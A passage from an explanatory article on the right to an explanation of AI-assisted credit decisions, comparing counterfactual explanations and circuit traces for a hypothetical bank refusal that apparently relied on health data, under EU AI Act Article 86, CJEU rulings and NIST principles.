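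The judgment doesn't prevent a language model from writing the explanation. The same kind of text might have been enough if the model had mentioned both the debt and the sick leave, and the bank's tests had confirmed that these were the data that mattered. The bank can't know which data mattered without running those tests.

Article 86 also requires the bank to explain the model's role in the decision, and the model's text doesn't cover this. For example, it doesn't say whether the officer checked the recommendation. The bank must also give the main elements of "the decision taken", and that decision is the bank's. If the officer ignored the recommendation and refused the loan only because of the debt, "Your debt is too high" would be a correct account of the bank's reason, even though it was an incomplete account of the model's.

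The bank could give the applicant a counterfactual explanation, telling her that the system would probably have recommended approval if she had owed €5,000, or if she had not mentioned her sick leave. This is close to what the CJEU suggested, and it gives her a reason to contest the decision. The explanation should include the word "probably" because the model's recommendations vary from run to run.

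The weakness is that the bank chooses which counterfactuals to give. It could mention only the debt, which would be true and useful advice, but the applicant still wouldn't know that the model had used her health data. To satisfy the CJEU's test, the bank has to look for the data that mattered and report what it finds, including any use of data that might be illegal.

NIST's principle of accuracy is stricter in one respect, because it requires an explanation to reflect the process that generated the output. Counterfactuals describe only what the model does. The model might have treated the sick leave as a sign that the applicant could lose her job, or it might have associated illness with unpaid debts. Both processes could produce the same 94, 12 and 9 refusals. The applicant can contest the use of her health data without knowing which process the model used.

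Under Article 86, the bank would also have to explain how the officer used the recommendation. If he approved the recommendation without reading her application, the counterfactuals for the model also explain the bank's decision. If he gave reasons of his own, the bank must explain those as well.

A **circuit trace** might show that features for illness increased the probability of "refuse". If experiments on the original model confirm those steps, the trace reflects the process better than the other two explanations do. But a graph with hundreds of points is the kind of detailed description that the CJEU considers insufficient, and the applicant couldn't understand it. Many banks also couldn't produce a trace, because they use another company's model and have no access to its activations.

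A trace would be more useful as evidence. An engineer could turn it into one sentence about the sick leave, confirm it with an intervention, and give the applicant that sentence instead of the graph. If the bank claimed the trace was a trade secret, it would have to show the trace to the authority or the court, which could hire an expert to read it.

The ISO/IEC specification doesn't lead to a single assessment of the three explanations, because the bank's engineers, its regulator and the applicant have different objectives. The trace could suit the engineers, and the counterfactuals could suit the applicant. A regulator who suspects discrimination would need tests on many applications, since none of the three would show how often the model penalises illness.

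### Doubts about the right to an explanation

An essay published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, welcomes the right to an explanation in Article 86 but argues that its practical effect may be limited. The right is secondary to the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems that may harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

The SCHUFA ruling strengthens this argument because it counts more decisions as fully automated under the GDPR, which leaves fewer for Article 86. In those that remain, a person had real influence, so it is useful to know what role the system played. For example, an applicant who learns that the officer disagreed with the model knows to challenge the officer's reasons.

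The wording of Article 86 could also let companies explain very little. A bank might send every rejected applicant the same letter, saying that an AI system assessed their finances and an employee made the final decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the right, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The same letter to everyone wouldn't do that. Courts could read Article 86 this way, as the CJEU did with the GDPR, whose text doesn't contain the words "actually applied" either.

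CK's case shows how long it can take to enforce such a right. She won a final judgment in October 2019, and more than five years later the courts were still working out what the company had to tell her. The contract would have cost €10 a month, and few people would go to court for so long over that.

She at least had reason to be suspicious, because the operator refused her even though the company had reported that her credit was very good. An applicant told "Your debt is too high" would have no obvious reason to ask a court to check that explanation, because it fits the bank's refusal.
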